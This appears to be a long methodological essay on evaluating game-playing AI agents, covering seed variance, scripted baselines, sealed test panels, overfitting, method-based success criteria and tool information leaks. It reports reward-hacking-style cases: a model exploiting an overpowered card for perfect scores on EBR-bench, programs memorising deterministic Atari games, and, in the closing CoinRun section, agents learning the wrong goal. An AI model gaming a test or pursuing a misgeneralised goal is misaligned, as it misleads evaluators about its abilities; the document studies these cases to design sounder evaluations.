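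The evaluator therefore also needs a simple scripted agent, which follows fixed rules such as "cut wood, make tools, dig down". Kanervisto and colleagues gave entrants in the 2021 contest a baseline that carried out a fixed sequence of actions. Scripts can do surprisingly well. The agent that found a diamond in 10% of its runs in that contest followed hand-written rules for everything except chopping trees. The program that won the 2021 NetHack challenge was also hand-written. A learning agent that only matches such a script has shown little beyond what the script's author already knew.

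The scripted agent should play each world several times, because one win may be a fluke and one loss proves little. Even ten losses in ten runs are compatible with a success chance of up to about 26% in that world. The evaluator can then subtract the script's score from the real agent's score, or group the worlds by how well the script did and compare the agents within each group. An invented example with 200 worlds shows why grouping is better. In 20 of them the script won at least half of ten trial runs. Each agent, including the script, then made one new run in every world:

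| Agent | Wins in the 20 easy worlds | Wins in the other 180 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 14 | 2 | 8% |
| Agent A | 18 | 6 | 12% |
| Agent B | 8 | 16 | 12% |

Subtraction gives both agents the same lead of 4 points over the script. But agent A wins 3% of the harder worlds and agent B wins 9%, so B is the better agent wherever the script is of little use. (The script needs new runs for the comparison because some worlds end up in the easy group only through lucky trial runs. Counting those runs again would make the script look too good there.)

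Subtracting the score of an empty answer can even give a negative result for an agent that has some ability. On τ-bench, the GPT-4o agent would get minus 3 points, though it probably solved some requests that an empty answer can't and failed some of the impossible ones by trying to help.

Finally, the evaluator should look at the worlds where a weak agent won. A diamond near the start is a legitimate part of the game, so the world can stay in the test with a label. A success recorded before the agent has moved is probably a bug. Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking cases where an agent keeps failing easy tasks, because the tasks may be impossible, and cases where an agent succeeds only at hard tasks, because it may have found a shortcut.

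### Do the seeds differ by more than chance?

Baseline runs can identify worlds that are easy for a weak agent, but they may miss worlds that are easy for the agent under test. Replaying the same worlds with that agent measures this more directly, provided the evaluator can tell real differences between worlds from ordinary variation between runs.

*Seeding for Success* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2025) measured how often the first player won with each of 200 seeds per game, across 15 tabletop games. Each seed fixed every card shuffle and dice roll. Copies of the same program played 1,000 games with each seed, choosing moves by trying out partly random continuations. The program's own random numbers changed from game to game.

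If the seed has no effect, all 200 win rates should lie close together. For a game that the first player wins half the time, the standard deviation over 1,000 games is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, and 99% of the win rates should fall between about 46% and 54%. Only about two seeds in 200 should land outside that range. In many games far more did:

| Game | Seeds outside the 99% range | Spread of the middle 95% of win rates |
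|---|---|---|
| Dots and Boxes | 0% | 6 points |
| Puerto Rico | 5% | 8 points |
| Dominion | 56% | 27 points |
| Hearts | 81% | 52 points |
| Poker | 95% | 99 points |

With some poker seeds the first player practically always won, and with others practically never. (The players had only 50 chips and a compulsory bet of 10, so a game was often over after one hand.)

The same test works for a world generator. The evaluator draws some world seeds at random, runs the agent $m$ times in each, and calculates the overall success rate $\hat\mu$. The evaluator then works out how many successes out of $m$ would be plausible if every world had the success rate $\hat\mu$, and counts the worlds outside that range. The agent needs fresh random numbers for each run; otherwise every world looks like a certain win or a certain loss. Goodman and colleagues also fixed all the seeds in several games and checked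 that play was then identical, which showed that they had found every source of randomness.

Running a language-model agent 200,000 times is too expensive, but large differences between worlds show up in far fewer runs. The weak agent from the first section succeeded 90% of the time in the easy fifth of worlds and 10% of the time in the others, or 26% overall. Suppose it plays 20 worlds, four of them easy, 20 times each. If the success rate were 26% in every world, more than 99% of worlds would give between 1 and 11 successes, and it would be rare for even one of the 20 to fall outside that range. With the actual rates, the four easy worlds will give about 18 successes each and about two of the 16 hard ones will give none, so about six worlds will fall outside the range.

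The spread in scores needs more careful interpretation with so few runs, because chance alone would give twenty identical worlds with a 26% success rate scores from about 10% to 45%. The share of worlds outside the range also depends on $m$, since smaller differences become detectable with more runs. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare that share with Goodman and colleagues' figures.

The test also can't detect a kind of world that the sample doesn't contain. If only 2% of worlds are easy, a sample of 20 random worlds has a 33% chance of including an easy one, and the evaluator needs 149 worlds to raise that chance to 95%. It therefore makes sense to run a scripted agent that uses little compute in many worlds, and the agent that uses more compute repeatedly in a few.

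Where a game has separate seeds for the map and for later events, the evaluator can test them one at a time. Goodman and colleagues did this for Catan, in which players settle a randomly arranged island and dice decide who receives resources. They found that 49% of seeds were outside the range when they fixed the island and varied the dice, compared with 28% when they fixed the dice and varied the island. NetHack's separate seeds for layout and play allow a similar experiment.

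### Seeds can matter more as players improve

Goodman and colleagues repeated the experiment with players that chose moves at random and with players that had 2, 10, 50 or 250 milliseconds to think. In most of the games, the seed mattered more as the players improved, because stronger players are better at turning a good hand into a win. In Catan, the seed had no effect on random players, and an earlier study with a poor Catan program had also found no effect. With a better program, 81% of seeds were outside the range.

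Weak baselines, such as the random and scripted agents, can fail in every world even when some worlds are much easier than others for a strong agent, so their failures don't show that the worlds are equally hard.

In these experiments, however, two or three equally skilled players competed, so one player's good luck was another's bad luck. An agent alone in a world has no opponent that improves along with it. Once it can win almost every world, its success rate must vary less between worlds, as it does for NetHack experts. The seed probably matters a lot for a middling agent and little for a very weak or excellent one. This is consistent with the earlier point about rare successes, because a few easy worlds can supply nearly all of a weak agent's wins even though its success rate may differ by only a few points between most worlds.

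The ranking of worlds by difficulty can also change as agents improve. On 17% of seeds in Dominion, the first player's win rate at some middle skill level was clearly higher or clearly lower than at the levels just below and above it. About 2% would show this pattern by chance. Goodman and colleagues suggest that a slightly better player may pursue a benefit that a stronger player recognises as a bad bet, and that on some seeds the bet succeeds. Evaluators should therefore measure the worlds' difficulty again when they get a much stronger agent.

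## Choosing the worlds to test on

Evaluators should settle the rules for choosing worlds before the agent plays any of them. Once they know how much the worlds differ, they may be tempted to build the test from worlds that look typical or fair, which gives them a new way to influence the score.

### Random seeds or chosen ones

The simplest rule is to draw seeds at random. The average score is then an unbiased estimate of $\mu$, the agent's success rate over all the worlds the generator makes, and nobody has to judge which worlds are fair. But random sampling is inefficient for studying rare worlds. If one world in 50 starts the player on a small island, an evaluator interested in such starts has to generate about 50 worlds to get one.

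Picking worlds by hand avoids the waste, but the average score then depends on which worlds the evaluator picked. The weak agent from the first section succeeds 90% of the time in the easy fifth of worlds and 10% of the time elsewhere. On a panel of 25 easy and 25 hard worlds, its expected score is 50%, almost twice its true rate of 26%. The evaluator can correct this by weighting each group's average by that group's share of the generator's output. This works if the worlds within each group are a random draw and the evaluator knows the shares, for instance from running a script in many random worlds.

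A random draw should also cover the generator's whole range of seeds. Using seeds 1 to 50 is convenient, but other developers have probably used the same small numbers, and a weak generator may build related worlds from neighbouring seeds. tck.mn's *Correlated randomness in Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes a similar flaw in that game, which uses separate random number generators for different kinds of event and starts each one from the run's seed plus a fixed number. The generators' formula is almost linear, so starting numbers that differ by a known amount give related results. In one beta version, the first fight dropped a potion 76% of the time in one opening area and 4% in the other. GosuGamers reported that the developer confirmed the problem. These correlations were within a single run, but seeds 1, 2 and 3 also differ by known amounts, so the same formula could link runs with neighbouring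 seeds.

### How agents overfit to known worlds

A fixed panel of worlds makes scores comparable over time because later agents face the same worlds as earlier ones. The evaluator also has to measure the baselines only once. MC-EvoBench, a Minecraft benchmark, uses a single fixed world. The danger of a fixed panel is that agents and their developers become familiar with its worlds.

This happened with Atari games. Go-Explore could replay stored actions in *Montezuma's Revenge* because the Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested a program called the Brute that exploits this lack of randomness. It stores the action sequences it has tried and the scores that followed. Because nothing varies, one trial is enough to learn a sequence's score. The Brute follows the best sequence it has found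 and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one.

Their remedy was "sticky actions". At every step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen:

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
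|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

The Brute scored twice as high as DQN in two of these games, but it lost about nine-tenths of its score under sticky actions, which sometimes repeat an agent's previous action. DQN's scores changed little. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turned sticky actions on by default. They usually lowered scores in that framework, but Rainbow, a stronger agent, stayed ahead of DQN.

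Machado and colleagues also considered random starts, such as letting the game run for a random number of steps before the agent takes over. This stops the simplest replays, but everything after the start is still predictable, and programs like the Brute still do well. Sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence of keystrokes, but they don't stop an agent from using a memorised map. A Minecraft agent that knows where the diamond is can correct for a repeated step and carry on. The evaluator has to put the agent in a world it has never seen to find out whether it can search.

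*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with Procgen, a set of 16 small games with generated levels. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, always starting at the first and moving on when they succeeded. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. When Cobbe and colleagues then chose the level sequences at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

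Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In the NetHack experiments described earlier, the gap was narrow with about 1,000 seeds or more, so no single number is safe for every game. Because the largest sets required too much computation for regular use, Cobbe and colleagues recommended training on 500 levels per game and testing on unseen ones.

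An agent can overfit to the test worlds without being trained on them. A language-model agent may keep notes on these worlds between runs, and its developer may adjust the prompt or the harness until the agent wins in them. Some Atari researchers similarly tuned their learning settings on the whole collection of games, or even separately for each game. Machado and colleagues advise tuning on some games and testing on others.

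Testing on held-out seeds also works for a harness. *AlphaDefect* (2026), which presents an agent for Slay the Spire 2, cites DemoEvolve, a project that used human demonstrations to improve a language model's harness. On held-out seeds, the average floor the model reached rose from 18 to 29. If the developers had measured the gain on their development seeds, part of it could have come from fitting the harness to those seeds.

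Drawing fresh worlds for every test prevents memorisation, but two agents tested a month apart face different worlds, and part of the gap between their scores is luck. A reasonable compromise is to keep one panel of worlds for development and draw a new one for each round of testing. Every agent in the round plays the new panel, including the best agent from the previous round.

### How many worlds

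The number of worlds needed depends on how precise the score has to be and how much scores vary between worlds. As a rough guide, if an agent wins half the time and plays each world once, its measured win rate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points on 50 random worlds and 3.5 points on 200.

Fifty worlds can be too few to compare win rates when wins are rare. *sts-rl-agent* is a small neural network that makes the decisions outside combat in Slay the Spire. On the same 50 held-out seeds, it won seven runs (14%) and the standard bot won three (6%). If both had a true win rate of 10% and their results were independent, a gap of at least four wins would still occur about one time in four. The network also reached a higher floor on average, 42.5 compared with 31.2, which is probably better evidence of an improvement because every run contributes to the average.

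### Controlled and random starts

A seed fixes the world, but the evaluator can still choose where the agent begins and what it carries. *MCU* uses a language model to configure each of its 3,452 basic tasks, setting the biome (a type of landscape, such as forest or desert), the weather, the agent's equipment and the animals nearby. For diamond mining, the configuration supplies an iron pickaxe and diamond ore, so the agent doesn't have to make the tool or find a suitable cave. *MCU* also randomizes details such as where the ore lies, which keeps the agent from learning one fixed solution.

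The configuration can also set the difficulty. One version of a sheep hunt gives the agent a wooden sword and puts the sheep eight blocks away, while another gives it a diamond sword and puts the sheep five blocks away.

Starting the agent in a suitable biome removes the luck involved in finding one, but it also removes the test of whether the agent can find one. Suppose agent A reaches a place with diamonds in 30% of runs and gets a diamond in 80% of those. Agent B reaches such a place in 80% of runs but gets a diamond in only 30% of those. From a random start, both succeed in 24% of runs. From a start beside the ore, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 30%.

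An evaluator who used only the controlled start would conclude that A is much better at obtaining diamonds, although the two are equally good in a full game. If the evaluator used only the random start, they wouldn't learn that A needs to get better at exploring and B at mining. For a claim about the whole task, the main result should come from the random start, and the controlled start can help explain it.

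A controlled start also replaces the generator's mix of situations with what a person, or in MCU a language model, considers typical. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) raises a similar problem with generated training levels, which may not have the same mix as levels designed by people. Machado and colleagues point out that scores from different starting points may not be comparable. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it takes over near the end.

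### Difficulty as a setting

If a game has a difficulty setting, the evaluator can choose the difficulty openly and leave less of it to the seed. SpireClimb, published by Chen and Benjamin Ou in October 2026, does this for Slay the Spire. The leading models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though such models could barely beat the game only months earlier.

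Reporting the two settings separately removes a large source of luck. Suppose a benchmark chose one of them at random for each run, and an agent won 90% of its easy runs and 20% of its hard ones. Its long-run score would be 55%, which doesn't describe its play at either setting. A test of 20 runs would usually include between 6 and 14 easy ones, so the expected score would range from 41% to 69%. Ten runs at each setting would remove that variation without adding runs.

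The seed still matters within a difficulty setting. Cobbe and colleagues note that "easy" and "hard" in Procgen describe the whole collection of levels, and that individual levels vary a great deal in difficulty under both settings. An evaluator who reports a result for the hardest setting therefore has to say how many seeds the agent played and how they were drawn.

A win rate is also hard to interpret without the difficulty setting. In *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*, Kaneko (2026) reports that the AlphaDefect agent wins 80% of the time at Ascension 10 of Slay the Spire 2 (Ascensions are the game's difficulty levels). DemoEvolve's results are for Ascension 0, so even a higher win rate there would not show that it plays better than AlphaDefect.

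### What to do with impossible worlds

Some failures at a hard setting may come from worlds that no player could win, but in Slay the Spire these probably explain only a small share of failures. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes an engine trained only for this game that won 90 of 100 runs with one character at Ascension 20, the highest level, without knowing the seed. At most ten of those runs could have been unwinnable. If SpireClimb's hardest runs are similar, most of the language models' losses were in worlds that a better player could have won.

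Leaving a few impossible worlds in the test does little harm. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are solvable, although the generator doesn't guarantee it. If 5% of worlds were impossible, the highest possible score would be 95%, and a 20-point gap between two agents on the solvable worlds would shrink to 19 points.

Removing impossible worlds can do more damage than leaving them in, because the reference agent used to identify them may also fail in worlds that are merely hard. Suppose 60 of 100 worlds are ordinary, 35 are hard and 5 are impossible. The reference agent wins 90% of its attempts in the ordinary worlds and 20% in the hard ones, and the evaluator keeps every world the agent wins at least once in three attempts. Nearly all the ordinary worlds remain, but only about 17 of the hard ones do. An agent that wins 80% of ordinary worlds and 10% of hard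 ones would score about 54% on the 95 solvable worlds, but about 64% on the filtered panel.

The evaluator should therefore remove a world only if it can be proved impossible. In a small grid, a program can try every reachable position and show that none leads to the goal. Minecraft is too large for that, so a world that the reference agent can't solve should stay in the test, labelled as unsolved. In MCU, a language model checks the configurations it generated, which can catch a mistake such as supplying only cows for a sheep hunt, and a simulator then checks that the commands run. But a world can pass both checks and still be impossible to finish in time.

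### Making a sealed panel

A sealed panel is one that nobody has used for development and that the evaluator opens once, for the final test. An experiment in XLand-MiniGrid, for example, used a sealed panel of 64 maps.

The seeds should come from a published rule. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), a study of how language-model agents choose tools, lists five master seeds (17, 42, 101, 2024 and 31337) and derives the rest from them with a standard function, so other researchers can repeat its 1,000 trials with the same seeds. This rule is weaker for a sealed panel, because a reader can't tell whether somebody tried other master seeds first, and a developer who knows the rule can generate the test worlds in advance.

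An evaluator can avoid both problems by taking the master seed from a number that nobody can know yet, such as the first draw of a named lottery after the developers have frozen the agent. Another option is to draw the seeds in secret and publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the list. The evaluator publishes the list itself after the test, and anyone can check that it matches. (The list has to contain enough randomness that nobody can find it by guessing.)

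Different seeds can produce the same world. For example, an open room of 5 by 5 cells might contain an agent, a ball and a key, all in different cells, with the agent facing one of four directions. There are only $25\times24\times23\times4=55{,}200$ possible layouts. An agent trained on 10,000 random layouts would have seen about 17% of all possible ones. In a sealed panel of 64 random layouts, about 11 would be exact copies of training layouts, even if all the seed numbers were new.

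To find the copies, the evaluator lists each world's walls, objects, and the agent's position and direction in a fixed order, leaving out the seed number. A program hashes each list and compares the result with the hashes of all the worlds used in development. If a test world matches, the evaluator replaces it with the next one the rule produces. This catches only exact copies, so a mirror image of a training map would pass. In Minecraft, where the terrain is practically endless, the evaluator can hash a fixed area around the start.

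Next, a reference agent or a human player checks that the worlds can be solved. Anyone who has played the sealed worlds knows what is in them, so they should not work on the agent or its harness until the test is over.

Seeds work only with the game version they came from, so the evaluator should also keep a copy of that version. One patch for Slay the Spire 2, listed by Untapped.gg, changed 38 cards and 10 relics (objects that give lasting bonuses) and reworked the random number generation. On the day of the test, the evaluator can regenerate the worlds and check that their hashes still match.

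Developers should open the panel only once, because repeated tests let them pick a lucky result. If they try five versions of an agent on 64 sealed maps, and each version has a 50% chance of winning on each map, the best of the five will score about 57% on average, even though all five are equally good. Once developers have seen results from the panel, they can still use it as a development panel, but the next final test needs new worlds.

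Discarding worlds after seeing the results is also selection, even when each decision seems fair. Suppose an agent wins 20 of 50 worlds. The evaluator looks through the 30 losses, finds eight worlds with no iron near the start and removes them as unfair. The score rises from 40% to 48%. But nobody looked through the 20 wins for worlds with iron beside the starting point. If starts without iron should not count, the evaluator must write that rule before the test and apply it to every world, whether the agent won or lost. The evaluator should also decide in advance when to repeat a run that crashes.

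Some problems become visible only in the results. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of its researchers, GPT-6 Astra exploited one overpowered card to get a perfect score in more than half of its attempts at EBR-bench, a test that uses the board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI banned the card and now tests all recent models under the new rule. It warns that their scores may not be directly comparable with older ones, although it is fairly confident that the ban would not have changed the older models' scores. An evaluator who finds a broken world should go further by publishing the original score, fixing the rule and running every agent again on new worlds.

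## Writing success criteria that require a particular method

An outcome criterion defines success only by the end state, such as the agent holding a diamond. A method criterion also requires the agent to have reached that state by a specified method. A lucky find and a skilled search often end in the same state, so only a method criterion can distinguish them within a single run.

### Two diamonds

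Suppose two agents each finish a Minecraft run with one diamond. The first took it from a chest in a village near its starting point. The second cut wood, mined and smelted iron, made an iron pickaxe, dug down and mined diamond ore. Both succeed under the rule "holds a diamond", but only the second succeeds under the rule "mined a diamond with an iron pickaxe it made itself". The first run is no evidence that agents can work through the whole chain of tools.

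A task's name doesn't show whether the agent must use a particular method. In *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent passes the "craft_iron_pickaxe" stage when its inventory contains an iron pickaxe, so a pickaxe from a village chest would pass too. In EviCraft, the Minecraft benchmark by Yi and colleagues, an agent reaches the diamond milestone by holding a diamond, wherever it came from. These are reasonable outcome criteria, but someone who reads only the stage names could mistake them for method criteria.

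### Turning a method into checks

To apply a method criterion, the evaluator needs a log of what happened in the game, with the time and the player for each event. The rule about the self-made pickaxe then becomes four checks:

| Check | What the log must show | What the check excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start | The agent's inventory is empty at the first step | Tools or diamonds supplied by the set-up |
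| Tool crafted | The agent crafts an iron pickaxe at time $t_1$ | A pickaxe from a chest or a teammate |
| Block broken | The agent breaks diamond ore with that pickaxe at $t_2>t_1$ | Ore that an explosion or another player broke |
| Item origin | The agent picks up a diamond from that ore at $t_3>t_2$ | A diamond from a chest |

The checks have to be linked, so that the diamond the agent holds at the end is the one it mined. Suppose the evaluator only checks whether the agent ever crafted an iron pickaxe, ever broke diamond ore, and holds a diamond at the end. An agent could craft the pickaxe and break the ore, lose the diamond in lava, and later find another in a chest. The evaluator would accept this run, which is a false positive.

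Minecraft doesn't track individual diamonds, so the evaluator can't tell from the inventory where a diamond came from. Instead, the evaluator can record the cause each time the agent's diamond count goes up, and accept the run if at least one increase came from ore that the agent broke with its own pickaxe.

Leaving one block name out of a success rule can cause a false negative. In recent versions of Minecraft, diamond ore in the deepest rock is a separate block called "deepslate_diamond_ore". A rule that lists only "diamond_ore" would reject an agent that did everything right but mined the deeper block.

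The evaluator should therefore try the rule on short scripted scenes with known answers, then read a random sample of real runs and compare. Let $m$ be the share of runs that truly use the required method, $f$ the share of other runs that the rule wrongly accepts, and $g$ the share of true successes that it misses. The rule then accepts a share $q$ of all runs, and the evaluator can work back to $m$:

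$$q=m(1-g)+(1-m)f,\qquad m=\frac{q-f}{1-f-g}.$$

With $f=3\%$ and $g=10\%$, an accepted share of 20% corresponds to a true share of 19.5%, because the errors nearly cancel. But an accepted share of 4% corresponds to a true share of only 1.1%, and most of the recorded successes are mistakes. As with easy worlds, the distortion is worst when real successes are rare.

### When the tool does the searching

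A run can pass all four checks even though the agent never searched for anything. Language-model agents in Minecraft usually call ready-made routines, such as one that mines a block of a given type, instead of pressing keys. Yi and colleagues explain that in the standard toolkits, such a routine scans the terrain that the game has loaded around the player, picks a matching block without checking whether the player could see it, and walks the player there. One call is enough to find a diamond buried in solid rock. The log then shows a crafted pickaxe, a broken ore block and a diamond, as the rule requires.

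Yi and colleagues read the released code of five earlier systems and found that the tools in all five used hidden game data to choose targets. In four of the systems, the tools searched up to 32 or 48 blocks from the player. Some developers had tried to prevent this kind of help. ADAM, for example, removes hidden data from what its planning model reads, but its tools still use that data to choose where to go.

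There are three places where such facts can enter: the description of the surroundings that the model receives each turn, the answers to its questions about the world, and the data that tools read while they run. Yi and colleagues' requirement, which they call evidence closure, covers all of them. Let $E_t$ be the agent's evidence up to time $t$, meaning what it has seen or touched, its own health, position and inventory, and any pictures it requested. The agent and its tools are evidence-closed if every decision $d_t$, including a tool's choice of target or route, depends on the world only through $E_t$. For any two worlds $x$ and $x'$ that have given the agent the same evidence so far,

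$$P(d_t\mid E_t,x)=P(d_t\mid E_t,x').$$

An evidence-closed agent may know that diamonds lie deep underground, and it may dig in the right direction by luck. But it can't dig left more often in worlds where the diamond is on the left, unless it has seen some sign that the diamond is there.

EviCraft enforces this in the game server, so it doesn't rely on the agent to follow an instruction. The server can run under two sets of rules, or regimes:

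- In the perception-grounded regime, the server traces lines of sight from the character's eyes in every direction and records the first surface that each one meets, up to 64 blocks away. It also records blocks that the character touches or changes. It drops a record after 20 seconds if the character hasn't seen the block again.
- In the loaded-state regime, the server gives the tools every block in the loaded terrain, at least 64 blocks in each horizontal direction and over the full height of the world. This reproduces what the standard toolkits do.

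The agent, the tools and the worlds stay the same, so a difference in results must come from the information available to the agent and its tools.

### Testing for leaks with paired worlds

Yi and colleagues also had to show that their software doesn't reveal hidden facts. They built pairs of worlds that differ in one fact the character hasn't seen. In one pair, the character stands in a closed stone room with an iron pickaxe, and a diamond ore lies behind the wall in a different place in each world. A fixed script queries the location of the nearest diamond ore and then calls the mining tool.

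In the perception-grounded regime, the script found no ore in either world. In the loaded-state regime, it mined the ore in both. Yi and colleagues then added a control in which the character saw the ore before the script made its calls, and the script mined it in both regimes. The tool therefore worked, and it had failed in the closed room only because it lacked information about the ore.

Other pairs tested outdated knowledge. The character sees a sheep, a wall goes up, and the sheep either stays or moves six blocks while out of sight. An evidence-closed tool has to head for the old position in both worlds, even though the sheep has left it in one of them. The evidence-closed tool did so, whereas the loaded-state tool headed for the sheep's actual position. All 12 scripted scenes, including some that tested how the server updates and discards its records, came out as Yi and colleagues had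 specified beforehand.

An evaluator can use the same kind of test on any harness. If moving an ore that the agent has never seen changes the tool's first step, the tool is leaking the ore's location.

### How much hidden information was worth

In the main experiment, agents had one hour of game time to advance through 22 milestones, from a log to an active portal to the End, the dimension where the dragon lives. Yi and colleagues used ten worlds, seeds 100 to 109, and saved each as a snapshot. In five of them, they moved the starting point before saving, for example from a shore to a place further inland. Six models played every world five times in each regime, for 600 runs in total.

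For each model, they averaged the five runs in each world and regime, subtracted one regime's average from the other's, and then averaged the ten differences. An easy world raises the scores in both regimes, so most of its effect drops out of the difference. (The intervals around the results come from resampling whole worlds rather than single runs.)

When limited to what they had seen, the three mid-sized models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but reached the diamond in only 32% to 40%. With access to hidden blocks, they reached it in 76% to 94%. The strongest model reached it in 72% of runs without that access, which is less than any of the mid-sized models did with it. Comparing agents with different tools could therefore rank a weaker agent above a stronger one.

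The two regimes differ in range and memory as well as in line of sight, so Yi and colleagues changed one feature at a time. They measured the share of the gap that each change closed,

$$R=\frac{Y_{\text{changed}}-Y_{\text{seen}}}{Y_{\text{hidden}}-Y_{\text{seen}}},$$

where $Y$ is the average score, $Y_{\text{seen}}$ under the perception-grounded rules and $Y_{\text{hidden}}$ under the loaded-state rules. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored 139.6 points when limited to what it had seen and 176.8 with hidden blocks. When Yi and colleagues removed only the line-of-sight test, it scored 174.2, so $R=34.6/37.2$, or 93%. For GLM 5.3 Flash the figure was 96%. Halving the range in the loaded-state regime left the gap about as large as before, and so did letting agents in the perception-grounded regime remember every block they had seen.

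In another variant, the model could see and query only what was in view, while its tools could read everything. This alone recovered 70% of the gap for DeepSeek and 98% for GLM. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to a tunnelling tool, the tool returned a target's coordinates before breaking any blocks. Checking the model's prompt for hidden information would have missed most of the leak.

To test whether the perception-grounded regime makes diamonds unreasonably hard to find, Yi and colleagues gave 30 people the same information and tools as the agent. The stage they tested starts in a cave with an iron pickaxe and ends with a diamond one, and 22 people completed it. DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts under the same rules and in all 30 when it was also given information about hidden blocks, so the diamonds were findable but the model was worse at searching than most of the people. The stage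 used a single world, and success rates could differ in others.

The regime also makes the task easier in some ways, because the agent sees in all directions at once and recognises every block perfectly. When Yi and colleagues narrowed the view to a 110-degree cone, DeepSeek's diamond rate in the full game fell from 32% to 10%.

A claim that an agent can find diamonds by searching needs a rule about what information the agent can receive, as well as checks on events. If the agent's tools reveal hidden blocks, the claim should be about an agent with an ore detector.

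### Checking each stage

MC-EvoBench splits long tasks into chains of stages. One chain has ten stages, from seeing coal to surviving the first night. A program checks whether the game state meets the current stage's condition, such as holding at least four oak planks. The run stops at the first stage the agent fails. The main score is the share of all planned stages that the agent passed.

Song and colleagues tested agents on 12 chains. A null baseline that did nothing scored 1.5%. JARVIS-1, in which a language model plans and a separate controller carries out the plan, also scored 1.5% when its planner was a GPT model. So did Optimus-3, which has a different design. Other agents with a language-model planner scored between 1.8% and 4.9%. Three agents without a planner, which passed the instruction straight to the controller, scored between 7.5% and 8.4%.

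An agent that did nothing scored 1.5%. It got 10% on the chain with ten stages, 7.7% on a chain with 13, and zero on the other ten chains. Both chains where it scored begin with a stage called "scout_coal_source", which an agent passes when coal is visible. The stage's world has exposed coal near the starting point, and the program checks the condition before the agent's first action, so an agent that starts within sight of coal passes without scouting. Passing one stage out of ten and one out of 13 gives an average of $(10+7.7)/12$, or about 1.5%, over the 12 chains.

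To avoid this, the rule can require the condition to be false at the start and become true later. Another of Song and colleagues' measures does this by counting only tools and items that the agent lacked when its run began. On that measure, JARVIS-1 with the GPT planner, Optimus-3 and the do-nothing agent all score zero.

Stage checks also show which abilities a test never reached. Each agent made 42 runs that included collecting wood. Even the three best agents made planks in only 20 to 23 of these runs, sticks in at most 14, and a crafting table in at most two. Their failure to mine diamonds is almost no evidence of how well they can mine, because they hardly ever had a pickaxe.

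### Testing whether an agent has learned

Song and colleagues built their benchmark to find out whether agents improve with experience. They had to show that any improvement came from learning, since an agent might also do better on a second task because it still has a pickaxe from the first or is standing next to a forest. They therefore reset the world and the inventory between practice and test. Only the agent's saved memory carried over, and it couldn't change during the test.

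The test compared four conditions. In one, the agent had no practice. In another, it practised a related task, such as collecting birch logs and making birch planks before a test on acacia wood. A third condition replaced this with unrelated practice of the same length, such as collecting cactus and sugar cane, to show whether any extra play would help. The last used the related tasks in reverse order, to show whether the order mattered. The table gives the average share of test stages that the agent passed:

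| Test task | No practice | Related practice | Unrelated practice | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acacia logs and planks | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Wooden shovel | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Stone shovel | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related practice didn't improve this score on any task. It shows a 5-point gain for acacia wood when compared with the average of unrelated and reversed practice (35%), but that gain depends on one run. For the five agent seeds, which fix the agent's random choices, the differences were −50, +100, −50, 0 and +25 points. Without the +100, the average falls to −19. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −72 to +82 points, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether practice helps.

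All five seeds also used the same world, so even a consistent gain might not have held in another.

### The coin at the end of the level

Stage checks and event logs can't show what an agent is trying to do if a simpler goal would lead to the same actions. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game presented in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each level is generated from its own seed. The character starts at the far left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right.

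Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, and the agents had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

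They also made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test another explanation, that the agents were heading for the wall. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, the agent went through it and kept moving right.

Success on the original levels was good evidence that the agents could cross a level, but it was no evidence that they had learned to seek the coin. Checking that the character touched the coin wouldn't have helped, because it always did when it crossed a level. The evaluator had to change the levels so that reaching the coin and reaching the end required different actions.

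Even then, the success rate needs a baseline, since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a simple script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%. The 3.6-point difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. Armstrong and colleagues also found individual runs in which the agent jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

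Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then coped with coins in any position.

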